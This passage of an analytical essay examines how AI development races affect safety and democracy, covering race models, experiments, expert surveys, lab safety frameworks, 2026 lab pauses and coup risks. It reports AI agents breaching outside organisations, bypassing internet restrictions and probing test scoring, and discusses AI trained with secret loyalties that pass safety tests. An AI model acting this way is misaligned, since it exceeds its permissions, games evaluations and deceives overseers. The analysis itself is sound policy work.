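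Treating a state as a single actor causes a different problem. In the top row of the table, where teams know everyone's capability, the chance of disaster is 42 per cent if the United States and China are counted as two teams and 67 per cent if five leading companies are counted instead. Nothing in the model determines which count is right. The choice matters for policy because a government can impose the same safety rule on all the companies in its territory, but nobody can impose one on both governments. The companies and the government may also want different things. In September 2026, the heads of several American developers supported a slower pace and Trump did not.

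States race for prestige as well as security. *Emerging Technologies, Prestige Motivations and the Dynamics of International Competition* uses the space race to show that a desire for prestige can change when states compete and what they spend money on. Landing on the Moon was a single prize because people remember who did it first. A government that wants AI for prestige might rush towards a famous milestone even if coming second wouldn't harm its security.

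The most important assumption is that more safety always means slower progress. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a developer gives up one unit of progress for each unit of safety. If it gave up only *k* units, the leader's safety would be Δ/(*ke*), up to a maximum of 1. With a lead (Δ) of 0.2 and the highest enmity (*e* = 1), safety would rise from 0.2 at *k* = 1 to 0.4 at *k* = 0.5 and 1 at *k* = 0.2. Safety methods that slow progress less can therefore increase safety as much as reducing enmity between rivals.

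If safety helped a product win, every team would choose complete safety, so the number of teams, their enmity and what they knew about each other would no longer affect the risk. In the repeated race, an unsafe developer would still save the cost of precautions, but it would risk a setback without its main advantage, which is getting ahead.

Customers reward companies for safe products, since a business is unlikely to keep paying for an AI agent that deletes its files. Courts and regulators can also punish companies for dangerous products. Askell and colleagues add that the people who run and staff AI companies care about more than profit, so assuming that the companies seek only profit is close to assuming the worst case.

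Customers pay only for safety they can see and benefit from. They can't easily judge how safe a complex AI model is, and they have less reason to care about harm to others. Askell and colleagues give the example of facial recognition, where a company might spend a lot on preventing misuse and recover little of the cost, because the people whose privacy it protects aren't its customers.

A realistic race probably combines both kinds of safety. Suppose that precautions help a team up to a safety level of 0.7 and slow it down beyond that. The laggard then gains nothing by going below 0.7, so a leader that is 0.2 ahead can stay at 0.9 even at maximum enmity. The chance of disaster falls from 80 to 10 per cent, which would still be intolerable if the disaster were large. Competition could then keep improving the safety that customers notice, such as accurate answers and data protection, while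 developers neglected precautions against rare disasters that would mostly hurt other people.

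## Evidence on whether competition makes developers less safe

The best test of these models would compare frontier developers that have close rivals with similar ones that have none, but there are only a handful of frontier developers and they all compete with each other. Researchers have instead simulated a race with volunteers and asked experts for their judgement. There is also evidence from the companies themselves, in safety rules that mention competitors and in their decisions to pause work in 2026.

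### A race between volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online and paired them as heads of rival companies racing to develop a technology. In every round, each player chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward by one step and an unsafe one by 1.5. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

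The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them. Anyone who won or tied could still lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had worked unsafely, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 people.

The researchers registered their main predictions in advance, and the data supported none of them. Players who faced a maximum risk of 90 per cent were no safer than those who faced 60 per cent. Players' general taste for risk, which the researchers measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict unsafe play either. Players who faced a maximum risk of 10 per cent worked unsafely more often than the other two groups, but the researchers added this group after seeing how the first players behaved.

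The scoring may explain why 60 and 90 per cent produced such similar behaviour. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, a player whose rival always works safely can expect roughly these scores:

| Player's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe every time | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Unsafe every time | 109 | 49 | 12 |

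A single unsafe round is enough to win, and even in the 90 per cent group it carries only a 10 per cent chance of a setback. Cutting corners a little was therefore almost as attractive at 90 per cent as at 60 per cent. The result is weak evidence of how people would treat a risk that was large from the first unsafe step.

After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han searched the data for other patterns and found that the clearest was imitation. For a player who had just worked safely, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the rival had just worked unsafely. This looks like retaliation or self-defence, but some pairs may have been more reckless than others from the start. In a different analysis that gave each pair its own baseline, the estimate fell by more than half and narrowly missed statistical significance.

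The claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, has weaker support. After rounds in which both players had worked safely, players who were behind were more likely to switch to unsafe work, but the effect was barely significant in one of the two fullest analyses (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in the other (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just worked unsafely against a safe rival, the estimated effect was reversed, and those further ahead were more likely to continue doing so. The rules also gave losing players an unusual reason to be reckless. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player certain to lose risked nothing by working unsafely, whereas a real developer in second place can still cause a disaster.

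Exploratory results like these are useful for designing the next experiment, but they can't establish a cause. Chance produces some patterns in any large dataset, and nobody randomly assigned players to fall behind or to face a careless rival. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition made players act less safely than they would have alone. A better test would have some people develop the technology alone and give others a random head start.

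It is even harder to generalize from these players to companies or states. The players had no customers, regulators or safety staff, and their setbacks harmed nobody else. The imitation result is at least psychologically plausible. Earlier contest experiments reviewed by Fernández Domingos and Han found that people often take more risks when doing so improves their rank, when they are unlikely to win, or when the winner takes nearly everything, though the details of the contest matter a good deal.

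### What experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. In three rounds between September and November 2025, the experts judged how much harm 24 kinds of risk would cause over the next five years, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm for each risk. The worst level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or something the researchers considered comparable, such as a global collapse of democracy.

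Competition scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, tied for the highest score with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. The experts put its chance of causing a catastrophe at 16.6 per cent if companies and governments carried on as before, and at about 7 per cent if they took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. For the other two risks, the same precautions lowered the estimate only from about 21 per cent to 12. The experts apparently thought that ordinary policy could do a lot to reduce the risk from competition, although they may have had very different policies in mind.

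The survey can't show that competition reduces safety, because Saeri and colleagues assumed this when they defined the risk as a race "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". Only the 68 people who claimed expertise in competition rated it, and specialists may worry more than others about their own subject. When all 272 experts chose up to three risks that concerned them most, competition was not among the five chosen most often. The survey is also not wholly independent of the race experiment, because Han is one of the survey's many co-authors. A large number of those co-authors also took part as experts.

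The experts' comments show a disagreement that is not visible in the average. One expected companies to release models even when they knew that serious harm was likely, as car and chemical companies had done. Another thought there were "very easy things industry can do to cool race dynamics". For example, developers could jointly own an insurance company that would set minimum standards and police its members. The expert reasoned that no developer wants an accident that turns the public and regulators against the industry, but was less confident about rivalry between countries. A third described how competition could cause harm indirectly, with companies citing the race when lobbying for weaker rules and a change of political climate shifting the priorities of the government bodies that oversee AI.

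The experts on the panel disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme events much higher probabilities than people with a good forecasting record do. Only nine of the experts said they worked for a frontier AI company, so the panel knew more about AI risk in general than about how these companies make decisions.

### Safety rules that mention competitors

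OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and how much protection a model needs before release. A model reaches the "High" level if, for instance, it could help a beginner create a known biological threat, and the "Critical" level if it opens up an unprecedented kind of threat. The April 2025 version allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements, which in this context means lowering them, if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards.

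OpenAI's stated reason is that a release of this kind could raise the danger to everyone and "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards". The clause allows the change only if OpenAI judges that it would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announces it publicly, and remains more protective than the other developer "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". OpenAI added in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), that it would first "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed".

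The clause makes some sense, because if anyone can get dangerous help from a competitor's unprotected model, OpenAI's own refusals protect few people. But it ties OpenAI's minimum standard to that of the least careful developer. On a safety scale from 0 to 1, if a rival released a model at 0.3, a company at 0.9 could drop to 0.31 and still be more protective than the rival, provided it could argue that the drop added little risk. Competitors also affect OpenAI's routine decisions, because the internal group that assesses safeguards considers what dangerous models other companies have already released.

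The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raises broader doubts, arguing that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" and that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. The framework provisionally called for halting development at that level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European requirements, confirms that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

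Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the equivalent document, dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*. Semafor gave the purpose in its headline, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The condition about a lead implies a more specific reason, that pausing with rivals close behind would let them overtake the company.

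Anthropic's policy is the most direct evidence that competition weakens safety commitments. Under it, the company might pause work on a dangerous model if its rivals were far behind, but continue if they were close. *Racing to the Precipice* similarly predicts that a leader will take less care as its lead shrinks. An American frontier company's closest competitors are usually other American companies, so the pressure comes at least as much from domestic commercial rivalry as from foreign competition.

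Anthropic's actual behaviour may have changed less. A company that can drop a pledge by publishing a new version was never firmly bound by the old one, and a conditional promise it means to keep may be worth more than an absolute one it would abandon under pressure. Pausing alone might also have done little good, as the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggests.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some work later in the year, after losing control of their models during tests. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations in misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

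On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. According to OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

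The incidents are the obvious cause of these pauses, although OpenAI's written rule about Critical models may have contributed. Cost was a reason not to pause, since a company that stops training still has to pay for its data centres. Competition may have helped keep the pauses short. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, the day after its announcement, and OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. But OpenAI did not fully return to its usual practice, since it gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's full cybersecurity abilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

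It is harder to say whether competition caused the incidents. The tests could have been poorly isolated because of haste or because of ordinary mistakes with a new technology. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face attack and concluded that it seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored. This helps explain what the agents did, but not why OpenAI's containment failed. To attribute the failure to competition, investigators would need something like a record of managers rejecting better containment because it would delay a release. Historians have records of the pressures behind the 1957 reactor fire at Windscale in Britain, but AI companies keep most of their internal discussions private.

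OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run bypassed a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and announced that it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* linked the pause to earlier incidents involving American government websites. In both accounts, OpenAI was reacting to its own models' behaviour. It set no end date and said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place.

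A few days later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). This is the best evidence against a simple race to the bottom, because OpenAI held back a new model just as its rival moved ahead, the opposite of what the race experiment's title would suggest. Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and by the end of the month it was ahead of Astra on a widely used index compiled by the research firm Artificial Analysis.

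OpenAI's commercial interests may also have favoured delay. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and another break-in would have been especially damaging while a senator was investigating the first. In the meantime, the company could keep selling Astra and could also gain from unreleased models, as its mathematical manuscripts in October showed. The decision is good evidence that companies will delay a product whose faults customers and politicians can see, but weaker evidence that they will do so over dangers that customers would not notice or suffer themselves.

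Similarly, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed one of its Muse models because of safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. He also implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. A company can therefore be cautious about its own product without supporting any limits on competition between developers.

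Foreign rivalry played little visible part in these decisions. It matters more for proposals to slow the whole industry, such as Amodei's, which Trump rejected, citing the race with China. A company can fix a faulty model by itself, but it can't stop a foreign competitor from using a pause to catch up. This objection is stronger for longer and wider pauses.

### Offers to let outsiders in

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed three steps: evaluators from outside organisations working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to taking only the first step without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. The choice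 of which step to take alone fits the trust dilemma well, because a company that admits evaluators loses some secrecy and convenience but doesn't have to give up its place in the race.

Altman's reply suggests that competition can sometimes raise standards. Once one company makes a public promise, a rival that refuses to match it may look careless to customers, regulators and its own staff. Employees made their own appeal in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Their views matter commercially because skilled researchers are scarce, and a company with a reputation for recklessness may lose them to competitors.

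The evaluators could also make it easier for companies to agree to slow down. An outsider with access to both companies could reassure each that the other had slowed down, which would ease the problem of hidden progress in Fudenberg and Koh's model. How much this helps will depend on what the companies let evaluators see and publish. Access to finished models would reveal dangerous abilities, but evaluators would need to attend release meetings and read internal messages to learn whether managers overrule safety staff when a competitor is about to launch.

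## How a technology race could weaken democratic government

An AI model can weaken democracy if too few people control it, even if outside evaluators can show that it is safe. Critics of the race describe four ways this could happen. Secrecy could hide important decisions from legislators and voters, leaders could use a foreign threat to justify emergency powers, governments could come to depend on AI companies, and AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation rulers now need. These arguments are mostly about what might happen, so their strength depends on how well each step leads to the next.

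### Secrecy and rule by experts

A government that fears a rival will classify research that the rival could copy or learn to counter. Only officials, scientists and contractors with security clearance can then see what an AI system is able to do. They also end up deciding non-technical questions, such as how much accident risk to accept. Legislators vote on budgets with few details, and voters can't reward or punish a decision they never hear about. The legislature becomes less able to supervise the executive, and elections become a weaker check on the government.

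Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb* (2016) quotes a 1953 essay by Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, on what atomic energy had done to American democracy. Dahl thought secrecy had given a few people control over decisions that probably affected more people than any old-fashioned authoritarian leader's ever had. He allowed that this might be "a passing adjustment to a novel situation". But he doubted that ending the secrecy would be enough, because the choices were so hard to understand that the public might still be unable to control them.

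Three decades later, in a lecture in Santiago published as *Las armas nucleares* (Dahl, 1985), Dahl challenged the case for leaving such decisions to experts. Chile was then a military dictatorship. Dahl called expert rule guardianship, an idea that dates back to Plato. *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival but Democracy*, published by Foreign Policy in Focus, points out that guardianship conflicts with political equality because it assumes that only a small minority of citizens is qualified to govern. To deserve their power, guardians would need sound moral judgement, technical knowledge, and the will to serve the public rather than themselves.

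Dahl saw no reason to think that nuclear planners had better moral judgement than anyone else. He asked his audience to imagine two strategies. One offers a good chance of avoiding nuclear war indefinitely, but a war would kill almost everyone in the United States. The other makes war more likely, but the war would kill about a quarter of the population. Experts might roughly estimate the odds, but their training doesn't equip them to decide which risk the country should take. A government choosing between a slower AI programme and a higher risk of disaster faces the same kind of problem.

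The planners' technical record was also mixed. They put several independently aimed warheads on some American missiles. The Soviet Union did the same, as critics had predicted, and this made arms control harder. As late as 1982, the warning centre of the North American air defence command had no reliable emergency power supply.

Dahl distinguishes authority that people delegate from authority that they give up. Voters who delegate a decision to experts can take it back, while people ruled by guardians can recover their authority only by revolution. Secrecy creates a case between the two, because voters keep the legal right to overrule the experts but may not know that there is a decision to overrule.

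Law can bind even a secret programme. The United States requires its president to report covert operations to the intelligence committees of Congress, or in extraordinary cases to only eight of its leaders. Inspectors general can investigate from inside an agency. These arrangements let elected politicians ask questions, but legislators with clearance can't check the answers with outside scientists or explain their objections to voters.

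A government can also keep fewer secrets. Citizens do not need to know how an AI system works or where it runs to debate whether it should be allowed to fire a weapon. Van Buuren's *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* similarly separates the limits that nuclear weapons themselves place on democracy from those that come from beliefs about nuclear strategy. Van Buuren finds ways to avoid secrecy and excessive executive power, but no nuclear strategy sufficiently compatible with democracy. AI may leave more room for public decisions, since few of its uses require a president to decide within minutes.

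Dahl's objection to expert rule also applies to a democracy's ordinary secrets. The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* cites French nuclear tests in Polynesia, where secrecy made it easier to expose thousands of civilians to radiation. France had free elections throughout, but voters could not hold anyone responsible for harm that officials had hidden.

### Emergency powers and suspicion

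Fear of an enemy can weaken democracy even when the government hides very little. In *The Garrison State* (1941), the American political scientist Harold Lasswell described the extreme case, a society ruled by specialists in violence because of permanent foreign danger. Bomber aircraft had put civilians in nearly as much danger as soldiers, and he thought people living under such a threat might let military men take over from businessmen and politicians. Modern war needs everyone's labour, so the new rulers would also learn to run factories and manage public morale. Elections and legislatures might survive as ceremonies, and rulers could use war scares to keep the public afraid. Lasswell considered this future probable but not inevitable.

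A milder version is executive aggrandisement, in which an elected leader expands their power at the expense of legislatures, courts and other checks. The leader claims emergency powers and then uses them against domestic opponents, and because the stated reason is a foreign threat, opposing the powers starts to look disloyal.

South Korea came close to this in December 2024. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, citing North Korean communists and "anti-state forces" at home, and banned political activity. Lawmakers got past soldiers into the parliament building and voted the decree down within hours, and the Constitutional Court later removed Yoon from office. North Korea is dangerous, which made the threat useful as a pretext. But the legislature and the court kept working, and either could have stopped the process.

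An AI race would add the need for speed as an argument for concentrating power. Tom Davidson, who studies the long-term effects of AI at the research institute Forethought, explains this argument in an interview with Gultasli, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*. If AI made crises unfold ten times faster, a government that took a day to decide would fall as far behind as one that takes ten days now. People might then want to hand power to a single leader who could act quickly. Davidson thinks this would be extremely dangerous and would rather use AI to speed up democratic institutions, for example by having AI systems draft an arms agreement in a day for human leaders to accept or reject. This would work only if the leaders had time to understand the agreement.

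In *The Rivalry Peril* (2025), Van Jackson, an international relations scholar who served in the Obama administration, and Michael Brenes, a historian at Yale, argue that treating China as a great-power rival harms American democracy. According to a summary by the Sinica Podcast, they argue that rivalry makes dissent suspect, encourages the profiling of Chinese Americans, and moves public investment from social welfare to defence.

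The argument that military budgets harm democracy is the weaker part. In *‘The Rivalry Peril’ with Van Jackson and Michael Brenes* (McBrien, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), a Lawfare podcast, Jackson says that the United States paid $925 billion in interest on military debt during the first 18 years of the war on terror, and that a million dollars creates fewer jobs in defence than in education or health care. These may be good reasons to spend the money differently, but a legislature that prefers weapons to welfare can still be democratic. Jackson links the spending to democracy only indirectly. He thinks that Cold War military spending weakened the labour movement, and he sees that weakening as a source of many of America's present problems. The argument also applies less to AI, because private companies pay for most of the build-out and Congress refused Trump's request for a new office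 to support the Genesis Mission.

The argument about suspicion is stronger because people under suspicion can lose their rights. Jackson and Brenes cite the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme begun in 2018 to fight economic espionage. Its prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with hiding his Chinese connections from the Department of Energy, and dropped the case a year later. When the Justice Department ended the initiative in 2022, it denied that prejudice had driven its decisions but accepted that grouping the cases under that name had created a harmful impression of bias. Chinese espionage is a real problem, so not every such investigation is an abuse.

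Brenes also mentions a rise in anti-Asian attacks during the COVID-19 pandemic, which he puts at about 300 per cent. This is harder to connect to rivalry, because many of the attackers may have blamed Chinese people for the virus without caring about geopolitics. The connection is much clearer in the attempts he cites to bar Chinese students from American universities.

Rivalry can also improve a democracy. Brenes acknowledges that Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy supported civil rights partly because racial violence helped Soviet propaganda. He thinks this incentive has disappeared, because the contest with China is less ideological and American leaders regard their democracy as settled. Yet in the same interview he says Joe Biden presented the contest as one between autocracy and democracy, which gives critics a standard to hold the government to.

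Competition also gives a government a practical reason to stay open. Open societies may innovate better, because scientists can criticise one another's work and recruit talented people from anywhere. If the United States harasses researchers of Chinese origin, some will take their skills to other countries, including China. But this incentive is weak, because a politician benefits immediately from accusing researchers, while the loss to science takes years to show.

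### Dependence on companies

The American government relies on private companies for frontier AI, and routine purchases can deepen that dependence. An agency builds its work around one company's model, trains its staff to use it, and loses the people who did the job before. Changing supplier then becomes expensive and risky. The company also knows more about the model than its regulators do. When regulators propose a rule that would slow the company down, it can warn that China will benefit, and defence officials who need the model may take its side. If the regulators back down, unelected executives have gained influence over policy.

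In *Is AI Good for Democracy?*, a 2026 essay on his site Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that a handful of American companies are capturing enormous wealth from AI and that the American government increasingly uses its power to serve their interests. He thinks the arms races between people at home, in courts, schools, hiring and politics, are more important than the race with China that politicians concentrate on. The companies profit whichever side wins, because both sides have to buy their products.

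One of his examples is public consultation. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission invited comments on internet regulation. Broadband companies arranged for millions of fraudulent comments opposing it, and a 19-year-old student submitted millions in favour. By one estimate from 2025, people used AI to help write a fifth of the comments sent to America's consumer finance regulator. AI can help ordinary citizens write the detailed comments that officials take seriously. But officials then need AI to read them all, and the public loses if officials use it to dismiss people's views instead of considering them. This may weaken democratic institutions, but competition with China is not the cause.

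The essay is less convincing as evidence that companies control the state. Governments still have courts, police and armies, and they decide who may export chips or win a defence contract. A president could use that power to reward friendly companies and punish critical ones. This would weaken equality before the law and might make companies afraid to refuse improper requests.

Competition between suppliers limits what any one company can demand. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make models that can do many of the same jobs, so an agency that keeps its data and software portable can threaten to switch suppliers. That threat gives officials little protection against the industry as a whole, because companies that compete for contracts can still lobby together against a rule that would cost all of them money.

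Schneier on Security recommends antitrust enforcement, legal protection for human rights, and public alternatives to corporate AI. Even if a publicly owned model were not the best in the world, it could give officials the experience to judge what companies tell them and a fallback if a supplier raised its prices or withdrew.

The race makes these remedies harder to adopt. A government that expects the winner to gain a decisive advantage will hesitate to break up its strongest developer or move computing power to a weaker public model. The economic contest creates less of this pressure, because several good suppliers help AI spread through industry.

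### Replacing the people who can refuse

Even a dictator needs other people to carry out orders, and people may hesitate or refuse where an AI system designed for "complete obedience" would not. Gultasli quotes Davidson as saying that officials can question an unlawful instruction or slow it down, and that soldiers have a duty to refuse an illegal one. South Korea's Constitutional Court credited this kind of reluctance among soldiers and police, along with resistance by citizens, with giving parliament time to vote against martial law.

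80,000 Hours' *how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* argues that democracy flourished partly because industrial states needed educated and empowered citizens to use advanced technology and compete with other countries. AGI might remove that need by doing the citizens' work. This explanation is only partly persuasive, since the Soviet Union industrialised and educated its workers without giving them free elections. But workers who can strike have some bargaining power under almost any government, and they lose it if machines can replace them.

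*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over an established democracy.

The simplest way for a head of state or military commander to escape democratic checks is to replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader. A president might begin by automating offices to save money, then automate security forces to keep up with China, and each step could look reasonable. Courts and elections depend on officials and soldiers to enforce their results. Once enough of the government was automated, the president could ignore a court ruling or cancel an election without persuading thousands of people to help.

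The head of an AI company, or an employee with enough access, could also give an AI system a secret loyalty by training it to pass safety tests and serve the public normally until it had a chance to help that person seize power. If the army bought the system for its robots, a private company could gain influence over the armed forces without commanders knowing. AI systems that help train their successors might also pass the loyalty on, so inspecting only the newest model would not reveal where the loyalty came from.

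The last mechanism is exclusive access. A few people inside a company or government might have an AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, persuasion, planning or designing weapons. They could use it to build power gradually, before opponents understood what was happening. Davidson thinks companies may keep their best systems for their own research, because using them to build better AI could be worth more than selling them. A few hundred or a few thousand people might then control the most capable AI in the world.

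Davidson puts the chance of an intelligence explosion within five years at about 50 per cent. In such an explosion, AI systems would build better AI systems at a rapidly increasing pace. He worries most about improvements in software, because they need no new data centres that neighbours, journalists or inspectors could see. If such improvements compressed ten years of progress into one, a legislature might not learn of a dangerous capability until after someone had used it. These are one researcher's estimates of something that has never happened, and he sees a roughly even chance that bottlenecks will stop the software feedback loop.

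The race makes each of the three mechanisms easier, though any of them could occur without it. Fear of China gives leaders a reason to automate the army, companies a reason to keep their models secret, and both a reason to shorten the inspections that might find a hidden loyalty in an AI system. It may also strengthen the case for combining American developers into one national project. Such a project would be easier to guard against spies, but it would also concentrate power in fewer hands.

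*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If different companies made the AI for the army, the police and the courts, the head of one company could not use secretly loyal AI to control all three. Having several suppliers offers less protection against a president, since every system might obey the same lawful chain of command. The systems could also fail together if the companies trained their models on one another's outputs or copied the same flawed design. Davidson expects the high cost of computing to leave perhaps one leading project in China and a few in the United States, so governments may not have many suppliers to choose from.

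An AI system could also refuse illegal orders, as soldiers should. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want rules against using AI to seize power, and tests to check that systems follow them. Designers would have to decide what the system should do when a president and a court disagree about the law. They would also have to make the system resist a would-be dictator but not engineers who need to correct a mistake. Safety researchers usually want AI systems to accept correction, so protecting against coups this way could make accidents worse.

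Davidson still thinks democracies should try to build superintelligence before China does, because a world in which China had it and they did not would be very dangerous. He also expects that a coordinated pause may become necessary, and wants governments to negotiate its terms before a crisis. For now he favours much greater transparency about how companies train and test their AI systems.

### Winning a race to superintelligence

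Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating even if the United States wins and keeps the system under control. They start from the assumption, made by people who favor racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage over foreign militaries. Without that advantage, being second would be tolerable. But a system that can defeat a foreign superpower would also give the few people who control it a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country. Those people could carry out a coup that neither Congress nor the courts could stop. Democracy would survive only if they were wise and restrained enough to preserve it.

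Katzke and Futerman add that a race makes this concentration of power harder to prevent. Designers would need time and public debate to decide which constitutional principles should override an operator's orders, and a rushed, secret project would allow neither. A race would be a poor way to produce a superintelligence compatible with democracy, even if someone could design one. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an American victory would probably undermine the liberal democracy that the United States had raced to protect.

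The weakest step in the argument of *The Manhattan Trap* is from power over other countries to power at home. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, yet President Truman could not have used them to dissolve Congress. Similarly, a discovery that let the American navy find every enemy submarine might end another country's nuclear deterrent without helping a president arrest a judge. Superintelligence threatens domestic checks on power if it can also do the work of soldiers, police and officials, so the paper's conclusion depends on much of the reasoning in *AI-Enabled Coups*.

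The argument also doesn't show that the United States should hold back alone. Suppose that American democracy has a 50 per cent chance of surviving an American victory and a 10 per cent chance of surviving a Chinese one. If the United States has an 80 per cent chance of winning the race, racing gives democracy a 42 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1). If it drops out and China wins, the chance is 10 per cent. These numbers are invented, but if China would win unopposed, racing gives democracy better odds as long as an American victory is less dangerous to it than a Chinese one. Democracy's chances could be better still, say 90 per cent, if both countries held back. Katzke and Futerman recommend an agreement to hold back, with each side able to verify that the other is keeping it.

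Superintelligence may also not arrive as suddenly as the argument assumes. Katzke and Futerman accept that rivals could keep up if AI improved gradually. Gradual improvement would therefore remove both the hawks' reason to race and Katzke and Futerman's reason to fear a sudden concentration of power. It would do less to reduce the danger of obedient AI officials, because a government could automate a tax office or a police force with AI no better than a competent person.

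If AI could do scientific research itself, democracies would lose one of the practical advantages that freedom has given them in innovation. A government that needs thousands of scientists has to keep them willing to work, and Katzke and Futerman expect that strict security and surveillance would drive some of the best away from a national project. With automated research, a government could become more secretive and repressive without slowing its research.

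### How much of this requires a race

Most of these dangers would exist in some form without a technology race. The table separates what would remain if the United States had no serious foreign rival, what ordinary rivalry causes, and what a race to be first adds.

| Danger | No serious rival | Rivalry without a race | Added by a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Companies protect trade secrets and conceal hazardous knowledge | The state classifies military work | Secrecy spreads to civilian science that might prove decisive |
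| Emergency powers and suspicion | Leaders need another threat, such as terrorism | A lasting enemy is enough | A supposed deadline discourages debate |
| Dependence on companies | Firms gain power through the market | The armed forces need suppliers | Regulation looks like help for the enemy |
| AI replacing soldiers and officials | Lower costs are reason enough | Armed forces automate to keep up | Leaders have less time to test for hidden loyalties |

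Emergency powers depend more on having an enemy than on the technology. The historian Garry Wills blamed the atomic bomb for the growth of presidential power in the United States. In a review published by the Carnegie Endowment (2010), George Perkovich answered that the memory of Pearl Harbor and the contest with Soviet communism might have centralised power without the bomb. Rivalry with China could likewise centralise power without AI. If the United States and China agreed not to build superintelligence, they would still disagree about Taiwan, and American politicians could still accuse their opponents of being soft on China.

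Dependence on companies and the automation of government can happen without a foreign enemy, because businesses and agencies will adopt AI for being cheap and useful, whoever is ahead. Ending the race would give legislators more time to write rules and deprive companies of a powerful argument against regulation. But legislators would still have to write the rules, and a president would still have reasons to prefer AI systems that never refuse orders over human officials who might. A democracy would therefore need laws about whom its government's AI systems obey even if it had a perfect agreement with China.

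## What the nuclear race did to safety and to democratic institutions

The nuclear arms race is the best-documented technology race between great powers, because the governments involved have since opened many of their files. The United States tested an atomic bomb in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949 and Britain in 1952. All three later built hydrogen bombs, which use an atomic explosion to set off nuclear fusion and can be hundreds of times as powerful. The files show how a serious reactor fire happened as Britain hurried to develop nuclear weapons, and how nuclear secrecy affected American democracy over several decades.

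### Britain's hurry for a bomb

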